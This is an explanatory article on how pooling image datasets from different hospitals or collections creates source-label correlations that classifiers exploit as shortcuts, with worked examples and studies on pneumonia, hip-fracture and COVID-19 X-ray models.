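# Spurious correlations created by combining image datasets, and how to detect them

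## How combining datasets makes the source predict the label

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", usually with a score for how likely that label is. Developers train it on images with known labels instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the program's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual division of such data: a training set for learning the parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set, which developers hold back to measure performance on images not used in training.

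Labelled images are scarce, especially in medicine, so developers often combine images from several hospitals, scanners, websites or published datasets into one training set. The extra images often help, but combining them can also create a correlation that none of the original collections contained. If one hospital supplied most of the diseased images and another most of the healthy ones, an image's source predicts its label. A classifier can then improve its score by recognising the hospital from contrast, compression or a marker in the corner. A classifier that does this performs worse on images where the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

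Much of the literature uses "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" interchangeably, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A trained model has a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a link, so a training set can contain a spurious correlation that a given model never uses. The paper's running example is a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often, so the background correlates with the label in the world itself. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the correlation would come from how the data was collected. Pooling datasets mostly produces correlations of this second kind, though the distinction is less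 clear in medicine, where a referral hospital may really see more disease than a screening clinic. The correlation is still spurious there because the classifier is supposed to find disease in the image, and a hospital's scanner settings are not a sign of disease.

### Three ways in which pooling creates the correlation

In the most extreme case, each class in the training set comes from a different source, so the source completely determines the label. This happens when a developer combines healthy chest X-rays from one archive with diseased ones from another, as the makers of several COVID-19 training sets did in 2020 and 2021. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, gives an example in which each class comes from a different scanner manufacturer and the two manufacturers' images differ in some obvious way, such as average brightness. If telling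 the manufacturers apart is far easier than finding the disease, the classifier can reach perfect accuracy on the training set without learning anything about disease. On a test set in which each manufacturer supplies half the images of every class, its accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. A test set drawn at random from the original pool would not reveal the problem, because the source predicts the label perfectly there too.

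Pooling also makes the source predict the label, though less visibly, when every source contains both classes but the share of diseased images (the prevalence) differs between sources. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a breast-cancer classifier on mammograms from a US medical centre and a UK collection with a deliberately high share of cancers. In their test set, 0.9% of the US screening examinations showed cancer against 31.4% of the UK ones, so the odds of cancer were about fifty times as high for a UK examination. The sources can also be wards within one hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found wards in the same hospital that differed in both pneumonia prevalence and scanner.

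The correlation can also arise when a developer tries to correct a class imbalance. The original source contains both classes but has too few examples of one, so the developer adds more of that class from elsewhere. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 images, 100 of which show disease, and the developer adds 500 images showing disease from an outside collection. A classifier that labeled only the added images as diseased would be right on 1,400 of the 1,500 images, or 93%, but would miss every diseased patient at the hospital, where it would presumably be used.

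*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of Parkinson's disease that used recordings of people walking instead of images. Of the study's 133 labels, 98 came from sites with only patients or only healthy participants, and 35 came from a site with both. As a check, the researchers shuffled the labels within each site, which should remove any link between gait and disease. Shuffling changed nothing at the sites where every label was the same, and most of the apparent performance remained.

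### Two hospitals, worked through

Hospital A contributes 1,000 images, 40% of which show disease, and hospital B contributes 1,000, 10% of which show disease. Within either hospital, every image has the same source, so the source can't help predict disease. In the pooled dataset, 25% of images show disease, but the probability is 40% for an image from A and 10% for one from B, so the source now helps predict the label.

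Mutual information measures how much knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the label. If a yes-or-no label is yes with probability p, its uncertainty, or entropy, is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. When the source is unknown, the entropy is H(0.25) = 0.811 bits. Knowing the source reduces this to the average of H(0.4) = 0.971 and H(0.1) = 0.469, which is 0.720 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.09 bits, or roughly a ninth of the original uncertainty.

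*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for robot training data. It considers two factors, such as the robot's instruction and the camera's viewpoint, that are independent within each of two equally weighted sub-datasets. If the sub-datasets have no instruction and no viewpoint in common, the two factors share exactly one bit of information in the pooled data, because either one is enough to identify which sub-dataset an example came from. As a fraction of the factors' average entropy, this is 4/(4 + C), where C is the sum of both factors' entropies within both sub-datasets. More variety within each sub-dataset therefore weakens the correlation, and overlap between the sub-datasets lowers its maximum. The two hospitals overlap because both have both labels, so they yield 0.09 bits instead of one. The researchers also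 produced the effect on a real robot. They trained it on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and another instruction filmed from a second viewpoint. When they gave it the second instruction under the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

A tenth of a bit sounds negligible. Its effect on individual decisions is easier to see through Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after seeing the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

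The likelihood ratio of a finding is its frequency among diseased images divided by its frequency among healthy ones. Suppose a faint shadow appears in 60% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals, giving a likelihood ratio of 3. In hospital A, the odds of disease before looking at the image are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 2, a probability of 67%. In hospital B, the odds rise from 10 to 90, or 1/9, to 1/3, a probability of 25%. With a 50% cut-off, an image with this shadow would therefore be classified as diseased if it came from A but healthy if it came from B.

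One classifier uses only the shadow and labels an image diseased whenever the shadow is present. It gives these images a disease probability of exactly 50%, so this rule treats a tie as positive. A second classifier also identifies the hospital and applies the calculation above. It labels images from A diseased only if they have the shadow, and it labels all images from B healthy.

| Group | Images | Correct, shadow only | Correct, shadow and source |
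|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 400 | 240 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| A, healthy | 600 | 480 (80%) | 480 (80%) |
| B, diseased | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| B, healthy | 900 | 720 (80%) | 900 (100%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | 1,620 (81%) |

Recognising the hospital raises the classifier's overall accuracy by six points but makes it miss every diseased patient in B. In this literature, a group is the set of images with the same source and label. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier gets wrong most often. Here it is 60% for the classifier that uses only the shadow and 0% for the one that uses the source. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose this measure in *When More is Less* because overall accuracy can stay high while one group fails. In their study, adding a second hospital's X-rays often made a classifier worse.

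The other recurring measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. Ties count as half, chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The shadow alone has an AUC of 0.70 within A, within B and in the pool. Adding the source raises the pooled AUC to 0.79 but leaves it at 0.70 within each hospital, so the classifier is no better at telling diseased from healthy patients in either place. The pooled AUC rises because it also compares diseased patients in A with healthy ones in B, and the source helps rank those pairs correctly.

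Tsue and colleagues observed this in their mammography classifier and named it the AUC paradox. The classifier's AUC was 0.945 on the pooled test set, but 0.838 on the US examinations and 0.892 on the UK ones. It gave UK examinations higher scores on average, whether or not they showed cancer. Computing the AUC within each centre and then summarising across centres, as the biomarker paper recommends, avoids the inflation.

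It is even possible to work out how well a predictor would do that never looked at the image. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, derived the formula for pooled speech recordings, and it carries over directly. Score every image with its hospital's prevalence. Of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, the score orders correctly those with the diseased image from A and the healthy one from B, and it ties on pairs from the same hospital:

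(400 × 900 + ½ × 400 × 600 + ½ × 100 × 900) / (500 × 1,500) = 0.70

So the hospital's name ranks patients in the pool exactly as well as the shadow does.

### The two conditions for harm

A source-label correlation can do harm only if two conditions hold together. The source has to correlate with the label in the training data, and the classifier has to be able to read the source from the pixels. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the most accurate possible predictor for pooled data in a form that contains both:

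p(label | image) = Σ p(label | image, source) × p(source | image), summed over the sources

If prevalence and everything else that links image to label are the same in every source, the first factor does not depend on the source, so recognising the source does not improve the prediction. If the pixels contain no trace of the source, the second factor cannot favour one hospital, and the predictor averages across the hospitals. If the pixels only partly reveal the source, the effect is partial. A classifier that sees the shadow and is 80% sure the image came from A would give a disease probability of 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 58%. Later work on auditing measures the two conditions separately, as utility and detectability.

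In practice, a network can easily identify an image's source from its pixels. Tsue and colleagues trained one to tell whether a mammogram came from the US or the UK collection, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. The traces that identify a source need not be visible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the marks that file compression, resizing and camera settings leave in ordinary photographs. Their controlled test used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one at random to each category, and varied the share of images that got their category's setting instead of a random one. A weak link between setting and category barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images. As the link strengthened, that accuracy fell, while accuracy rose on test images with the same link. The networks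 also became better at detecting other traces, such as resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not tied to the categories.

Neither condition proves that a particular classifier uses the shortcut. In the five speech collections studied by Polak and colleagues, the source-only AUC was 0.697 and simple classifiers identified the collection with at least 97.5% accuracy. They treat this as a warning, since actual reliance depends on the representation and the training procedure. They found evidence of some reliance by shuffling the depression labels within each collection. Classifiers still scored higher in pooled testing than on a collection left out of training, and the gap in AUC grew from 0.003 to 0.060 as the source-only AUC of the combination rose. This supports the mechanism, but three combinations are too few to estimate how the gap varies with source-only AUC.

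### Why training favours the easy signal

Real images usually contain both traces of their source and signs of disease. A classifier could in principle use the signs of disease alone, but ordinary training doesn't require it to. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, attribute this to the training objective, which is to minimise average error over the training set. That average doesn't depend on which feature produced a correct answer, and if the source correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the signs of disease, the classifier learns to prioritise the source.

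Networks can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial datasets with two features, and separately controls how well each predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. In one setting, the harder feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the easier one 85%, with the easier one amplified 64-fold. Networks relied on the easier feature more than an optimal classifier would. This tendency was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in purely linear models. In images where the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, a standard image network tended to rely on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less well.

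In an older and starker experiment, recounted in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, so that either half was enough to give the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle changed nothing. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. However, the 2026 paper also reports that the highest-ranked components of such networks, examined alone, generally do pick up the vehicle, so the harder signal may be present in a network without affecting its answers. A proof summarised in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It shows that in a one-layer network, the corrections made during training steadily strengthen the simple feature, while those to the complex one fluctuate.

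This preference can depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers on images of digits with an added pixel that reveals the label. Plain stochastic gradient descent did better than the newer Muon optimiser when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright.

The amount of training data also affects which cues a network uses, and collecting more may not solve the problem. Marty and colleagues model training as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. With little data, training favours a crude shortcut because it is simple. With more, it favours a rule based on the object itself, whose greater accuracy now outweighs its extra complexity. With more still, it favours the most accurate predictor, which infers the source from intricate cues and adjusts for it. They tested this on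 digits with misleading colours as the simple cue and source-specific watermarks as the intricate one, and the networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. A brightness difference between hospitals resembles the colour cue, while a subtle noise pattern from a scanner is more like the watermark, so a small training set may keep a network from relying on it.

### When relying on the source is legitimate

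In the table above, the classifier that used the source was more accurate. It is the right choice if people use it only at A and B, the prevalences there stay at 40% and 10%, and the aim is to minimize total errors. Doctors reason similarly when they consider how common a disease is among their patients. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, say the choice depends on the goal. A classifier should use every informative feature for the best average performance, but only features whose relation to the label is stable from place to place for the best worst-case performance.

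Using the source reduces accuracy if the two prevalences are swapped, so that A has 10% disease and B has 40%. The classifier that sees only the shadow still gets 75% right. The one that also uses the source falls from 81% to 69%, and its pooled AUC drops from 0.79 to exactly 0.50, because its predictions still reflect the old prevalences, which cancels the information from the shadow. Overall prevalence stays at 25%, so a developer who monitored only that number would miss the change.

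Prevalence changes with the season, the region and how a hospital selects patients. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, simulated such changes on 30 medical image tasks. Their classifiers' probabilities became less trustworthy as prevalence moved away from its development value, and decision cut-offs tuned beforehand were no longer the best. Much of this can be corrected if the new prevalence can be estimated, and their correction needs no new labelled images. But it adjusts for the overall frequency of each class. The swap leaves that frequency unchanged, so the two-hospital classifier would need a separate correction for each hospital.

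This is a reason to supply the prevalence explicitly. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) presents a method that takes an estimate of each site's prevalence as an input. It outperformed the comparison methods on skin-lesion and chest X-ray data from sites outside the training set. Users can update an explicit estimate when the prevalence changes, but they can't do this with a prevalence that the classifier has learned from compression traces. That classifier will apply A's 40% at a third hospital whose scanner resembles A's.

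Even if prevalences stay stable, overall accuracy is not enough when errors in one group are especially harmful. The 100 diseased patients in B are only 5% of the images, but 81% overall accuracy would hardly justify a screening programme that missed all of them.

### Domain shift and differing label definitions

Domain shift is a broader concept that covers any difference in distribution between the training images and the images on which a model is used, whereas a source-label correlation exists within the training set itself. Either can occur without the other. If disease prevalence were 25% in both A and B, the pool would contain no source-label correlation, but the classifier might still fail at a third hospital whose scanner produces images unlike any in training. Conversely, a test set drawn at random from the original pool involves no domain shift, yet the classifier in the table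 misses every diseased patient from B in that set. The two problems interact when a shift in prevalence or a new source breaks a pattern the classifier relied on.

Castro and colleagues classify shifts by what changes. In acquisition shift, the scanner or protocol changes, and in prevalence shift, the frequency of the disease changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines covariate shift, the textbook case, as a change in the images that leaves the probability of each label given the image unchanged. The two hospitals do not fit that definition, because the probability of the label given the same shadow is 67% in one and 25% in the other.

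Castro and colleagues also describe annotation shift, in which datasets are labelled by different rules. Suppose radiologists in A record a faint shadow as disease and those in B record it as normal. Some of the gap between 40% and 10% would then come from the difference in definition. The two hospitals would label the same image differently, so a classifier would have to identify the source to match the labels for such images. Equalising the prevalences would not fix this. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution unless one knows how the definitions differ, and they expect that some images may need to be relabelled.

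## 2011 to 2018: classifiers learn to recognise datasets and hospitals

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested whether a classifier could tell which published dataset a photograph came from. Their task, "Name That Dataset", used twelve datasets then popular in object recognition, including ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, Caltech-101 and LabelMe. The makers of most of these had tried to sample the visual world as broadly as they could, so in theory the datasets should have been hard to tell apart.

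The researchers drew 1,000 training images from each collection and converted each image into numbers in four ways: a 32-by-32-pixel grey thumbnail, the same thumbnail in colour, a summary of the scene's overall layout, and counts of local edge patterns. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes using a weighted sum of such numbers, to identify each image's collection. On 300 new images from each collection, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising at the largest training size. Most people in the researchers' labs scored above 75% on an easier task, which used the three most distinctive images from each collection.

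Some of this success reflected what the collections contained. The classifier tended to confuse collections of whole scenes with one another, and Caltech-101 with its successor, Caltech-256. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped images of cars from five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

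### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers to find cars or people using one collection and tested them on six. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a classifier ranks images with the object above images without it. For whole-image car classification, the average was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. A random ranking would have scored about 5, so the classifiers had learned something about cars that also applied to other collections.

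The size of the loss varied widely. A car classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 on its own collection to an average of 26.7 on the others, while one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. Person classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet did better on other datasets, since some of those test sets were easier. A drop in score between two datasets therefore partly reflects how hard each one is.

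They proposed four causes. Selection bias arises when a collection favours certain kinds of image, such as street scenes. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the centre. Label bias comes from people using different names for the same thing. Negative set bias comes from the images that don't show the object. A collection can include only a tiny sample of everything that isn't a car, for example, so a classifier may learn to separate cars from that sample alone.

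To measure this last effect, they kept each detector's test cars but drew the negatives from all six collections. Average precision fell by 16% to 20% for detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, and barely changed or improved for the other three. One of their remedies was to add negatives from other datasets. This makes the negatives more varied, but if an added dataset supplies no positives, its source signature perfectly predicts a negative label, which creates the source-label correlation described in the previous section.

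### What recognising a dataset could not show

The experiment persuaded many researchers that image datasets were biased. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) treated the problem as well established in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. Others used dataset recognition to measure bias in collections ranging from brain scans to licence plates. But Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that on web-scale photo collections it mostly detects traces of resizing.

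However, the 2011 experiments did not test whether a classifier uses the source as a shortcut. In Name That Dataset, the classifier was trained to predict the source, so its success showed only that the source is detectable, which is one of the two conditions for harm. In the cross-dataset tests, each classifier was trained on a single collection, where the source was constant and could not help predict the label. The performance losses in those tests came from domain shift.

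How easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart is also a poor guide to how well a classifier trained on one will work on the other. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) repeated the recognition test on twelve collections using features from a neural network, which separated them much better than older features did. Two of the collections, ETH80 and MSRCORID, were almost never confused with each other. Yet a car classifier trained on the toys in ETH80 reached an average precision of 93.5 on MSRCORID, close to the 99.7 of one trained on MSRCORID itself. For cows, the figures were 4.1 and 97.2.

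Tommasi and colleagues found that cow classifiers did poorly on new datasets partly because of the negatives, the images without cows. A classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 9.3 on ETH80, but 51.5 when they kept ETH80's cows and replaced its negatives with MSRCORID's. When they trained on ETH80 and tested on MSRCORID, using negatives from the training dataset made almost no difference.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

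To show that a classifier uses an image's source, researchers needed to train it on pooled images for another task, then test it on images where the source no longer predicted the label. In 2018, Zech and colleagues did this with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from Indiana University's patient-care network for an external test.

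Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% among the 42,396 Mount Sinai images, 1.2% among the 112,120 from NIH and 1.0% (39 of 3,807) among those from Indiana. The researchers attributed the gap to Mount Sinai's sicker patients and looser labels. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia when it was mentioned only as a possibility, so the labels partly meant different things across the datasets, as in annotation shift.

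The researchers trained the same type of neural network on each hospital's images and on both together. Its AUCs were as follows:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Joint test (NIH and Mount Sinai) | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on the pooled data was about as good as the network trained there alone, but its AUC on the joint test set was 0.931. The joint AUC is high because, as in the two-hospital example, knowing the hospital helps to rank patients from different hospitals. If prevalences in the test set matched those in the full data, about 73% of the pairs used to compute the joint AUC consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Ranking every image by its hospital's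 prevalence gave a joint AUC of 0.861. Given its AUCs within the two hospitals, the pooled network must have ranked nearly all of these cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach 0.931.

An inflated joint AUC doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, though. The network trained only on Mount Sinai's images couldn't have learned that NIH had less pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 on the joint test set, above its AUC at either hospital. It evidently tended to give Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients higher scores than NIH's patients without pneumonia. Perhaps the Mount Sinai patients were more visibly ill, or perhaps NIH's images looked different.

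Zech and colleagues set a cut-off on each test set so that the pooled network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. The network then correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia on the joint set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai alone and 23% at NIH and Indiana. A hospital that bought the system for screening based on the joint result would get far more false alarms than it expected.

The pooled network had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, so the results don't show that pooling made it worse at a new hospital. With only 39 cases, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885 overlaps those of the other two networks. The natural comparison mainly shows that the joint test result greatly overstated performance at every individual hospital.

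### How visible the hospital was

A separate network trained to identify the hospital system was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One obvious clue was the metal token that radiology technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which looked different at different hospitals. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

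The researchers trained another network to identify the department within Mount Sinai, and it correctly distinguished the inpatient wards from the emergency department in all 6,254 portable test images. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The emergency images came from a different make of scanner, and the archive stored them with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers only noticed the inversion later, when they examined images by hand.

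### Varying the difference in prevalence

The strongest evidence for the shortcut comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues deliberately varied how strongly pneumonia correlated with hospital. They assembled five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. They also kept prevalence equal between men and women.

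| NIH prevalence | Mount Sinai prevalence | AUC, joint test | AUC, Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the prevalences were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the joint test set. As the prevalences moved apart in either direction, its joint AUC rose and its Indiana AUC fell. In the two most extreme cohorts, the hospital's name alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, slightly higher than the balanced network achieved from the X-rays.

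The rise on the joint test is well established, since each imbalanced cohort differed significantly from the balanced one. The fall at Indiana is less certain because the reported tests compare each network's joint AUC with its own Indiana AUC, but do not compare the networks with one another at Indiana. The confidence intervals at Indiana also overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the worst one). Still, the decline occurs whichever hospital has more pneumonia, as one would expect if the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

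### Scanners and care processes in hip X-rays

For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, from Mount Sinai's health system. They used 23,557 of them to train and test their networks. Besides fracture, they tried to predict five facts about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about the care process, such as the scanner, the department and how urgently a doctor had ordered the image.

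All 20 facts were predictable to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the order was marked as a priority and 0.78 for fracture. Most of these facts also correlated with fracture. A model that used only care-process information predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

To find out what the image classifier relied on, the researchers changed only the test set. They paired each image showing a fracture with a fracture-free image from a similar patient. Matching on age and sex hardly affected the AUC, which was 0.76. It fell to 0.67 when they matched on all the patient variables, and to 0.52 when they added the care-process variables. An AUC of 0.52 is about chance level, so the classifier could apparently barely detect fractures once scanner, urgency and similar clues were uninformative.

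The study's design probably made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers and fitted a simple classifier to those. The ten numbers captured the largest differences between images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. The images were only 299 pixels on each side, and the training set had just 572 with fractures. A fine fracture line could easily have been lost before the classifier was fitted.

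A second hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, kept an AUC of 0.99 after similar matching. They had used more images with a higher fracture rate, cropped each image to the hip joint, and kept the cropped image at 1,024 pixels on each side. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Adelaide data had fewer variables available for matching. But it suggests that a network trained on enough cases, with images that show the fracture clearly, need not depend on the circumstances of the scan.

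A classifier that uses such clues can also mislead doctors. A doctor who knows that a patient is elderly and has fallen may treat the classifier's score as independent evidence, even though the score already reflects those facts. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

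### The early case for more sources

Researchers still wanted more datasets. Kohli, Summers and Geis (2017) reported in *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* that the common complaint at a 2016 meeting on machine learning in medical imaging was that everyone was "data starved". Most public medical datasets had tens or hundreds of cases. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of the field's methods, found that 44% of studies took their data from one hospital and 12% from more than one. Researchers expected that combining more sources would give them a larger training set and a wider range of patients and scanners, and that a network trained on images from many scanners would be less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

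Early results on photographs had been discouraging. Torralba and Efros estimated that one LabelMe car image was worth only 0.26 of a PASCAL image for training a detector to work on PASCAL. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples. Khosla and colleagues trained one car classifier on four pooled collections and four others on one collection each. On the collections used for training, average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.699 for the pooled classifier and 0.743 for the separate ones. However, these classifiers were linear, so a single set of weights could not easily fit four different styles of image.

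Pooling datasets gave more favourable results for chest X-rays. In *A Strong Baseline for Domain Adaptation and Generalization in Medical Imaging*, Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2019) trained networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays using five datasets, individually and together, and tested them on five others. The pooled network's AUC on the unfamiliar datasets averaged 0.797, while the single-source networks averaged between 0.737 and 0.783. The researchers wrote that pooling gave the best result on all five, but their figures show that it was clearly better on two of the three Chinese datasets, tied on the third, and marginally worse than the best single source on the Canadian and Indiana datasets. Pooling still has an advantage, because a developer rarely knows in advance which single source will transfer best.

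The pooled network had about 631,000 training images, at least three times as many as any single-source network, so its advantage could have come from the variety of its images, their number, or both. Yao and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each test dataset, which avoids the inflation in the joint pneumonia result. But an AUC calculated within one source can still miss some of the ways a network uses the source. If a network lowers all its scores for images from one hospital by the same amount, their ranking and the AUC stay the same, even though many more diseased patients may fall below the cut-off.

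Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, cited the pneumonia study as a reason to train on data from *more* hospitals. They trained networks to outline brain tumours on scans from ten institutions, and measured the overlap with experts' outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. On test data from two outside hospitals, the overlap averaged 0.666 and 0.705 for networks each trained at a single institution, and 0.782 and 0.828 for a network trained on all ten. The pooled network also beat the best single-institution network at both hospitals. Again, the pooled training data were larger as well as more varied. Knowing which hospital a scan came from would also have helped less in this task, because the network had to mark where a tumour was, not decide which patients had one.

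The belief that training on data from more sources helps models generalise has persisted. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, lists multicentre training among the measures that improved performance on new data, although Compton and colleagues had already found that adding data from a second hospital often lowers worst-group accuracy.

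## 2020 to 2021: COVID-19 training sets with a different source for each class

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, each hospital supplied X-rays both with and without pneumonia. In early 2020, developers who wanted to detect COVID-19 rarely had such data. The large public X-ray collections predated the disease, so they could supply only negative images. Positive images came from new collections that researchers were assembling online. When developers combined the two, an image's source determined its label.

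### How developers assembled the training sets

The main source of positive images was a public repository that Cohen and colleagues compiled from figures in scientific papers and from websites. It held 144 frontal X-rays that might show COVID-19 when *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) surveyed the training sets built around it. One group had combined 50 images from the repository with 50 healthy X-rays from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and reported 98% accuracy. COVID-Net, one of the best-known systems, used 183 COVID-19 images, 5,538 of other pneumonia and 8,066 of healthy people. Its reported accuracy was 92%, on a test set with only 31 COVID-19 images. *Review of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Imaging Data Acquisition, Segmentation and Diagnosis* (2020) cites another group that used 70 COVID-19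 images and 1,008 of other pneumonia and reached an AUC of 0.952.

Several of these groups used the Kaggle collection, which consists of X-rays of children aged one to five. Most COVID-19 images showed adults, so a classifier could do well on such a training set by distinguishing children from adults.

These training sets were close to the worst possible case, because an image's source almost completely determined its label. The old collections had no COVID-19 images and the new ones had almost nothing else, so two of the four combinations of source and label were empty or nearly empty. As in Kooi's example of two scanner manufacturers, a model could get an almost perfect score on an internal test, one drawn from the same pool, just by recognising the source.

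The empty groups also rule out some of the usual remedies. A developer can't give more weight to a group that has no images. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on features that don't reveal the source, but if the source and the label coincide, removing information about the source also removes information about the label.

### Classifying X-rays with the lungs hidden

Maguolo and Nanni tested how much a network could learn from the edges of an X-ray. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a central 300-by-300-pixel square, which covered most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an early neural network for images, to identify which of four collections an image came from: the COVID-19 repository, the NIH images, a large US collection called CheXpert, or the Kaggle images of children.

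The network distinguished images in the COVID-19 repository from those in the other collections with an AUC of 0.928 for NIH, 0.987 for CheXpert and 0.993 for Kaggle. In a training set that takes all its COVID-19 images from the repository, this is the same task as diagnosing COVID-19, so the network could appear to diagnose the disease from images that show hardly any lung. It classified only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images correctly by source, but it seldom assigned an image from another collection to the COVID-19 repository. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions made little difference, and the lowest of the three AUCs was still 0.921.

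The researchers then trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 images from images in two of the older collections, and took the negative test images from the third. The AUC was 0.68 when they left NIH out of training, 0.62 for CheXpert, and 0.36 for Kaggle, which is worse than chance. Maguolo and Nanni explain that the network had learned what the two negative collections looked like and treated anything else as COVID-19, including the children's X-rays.

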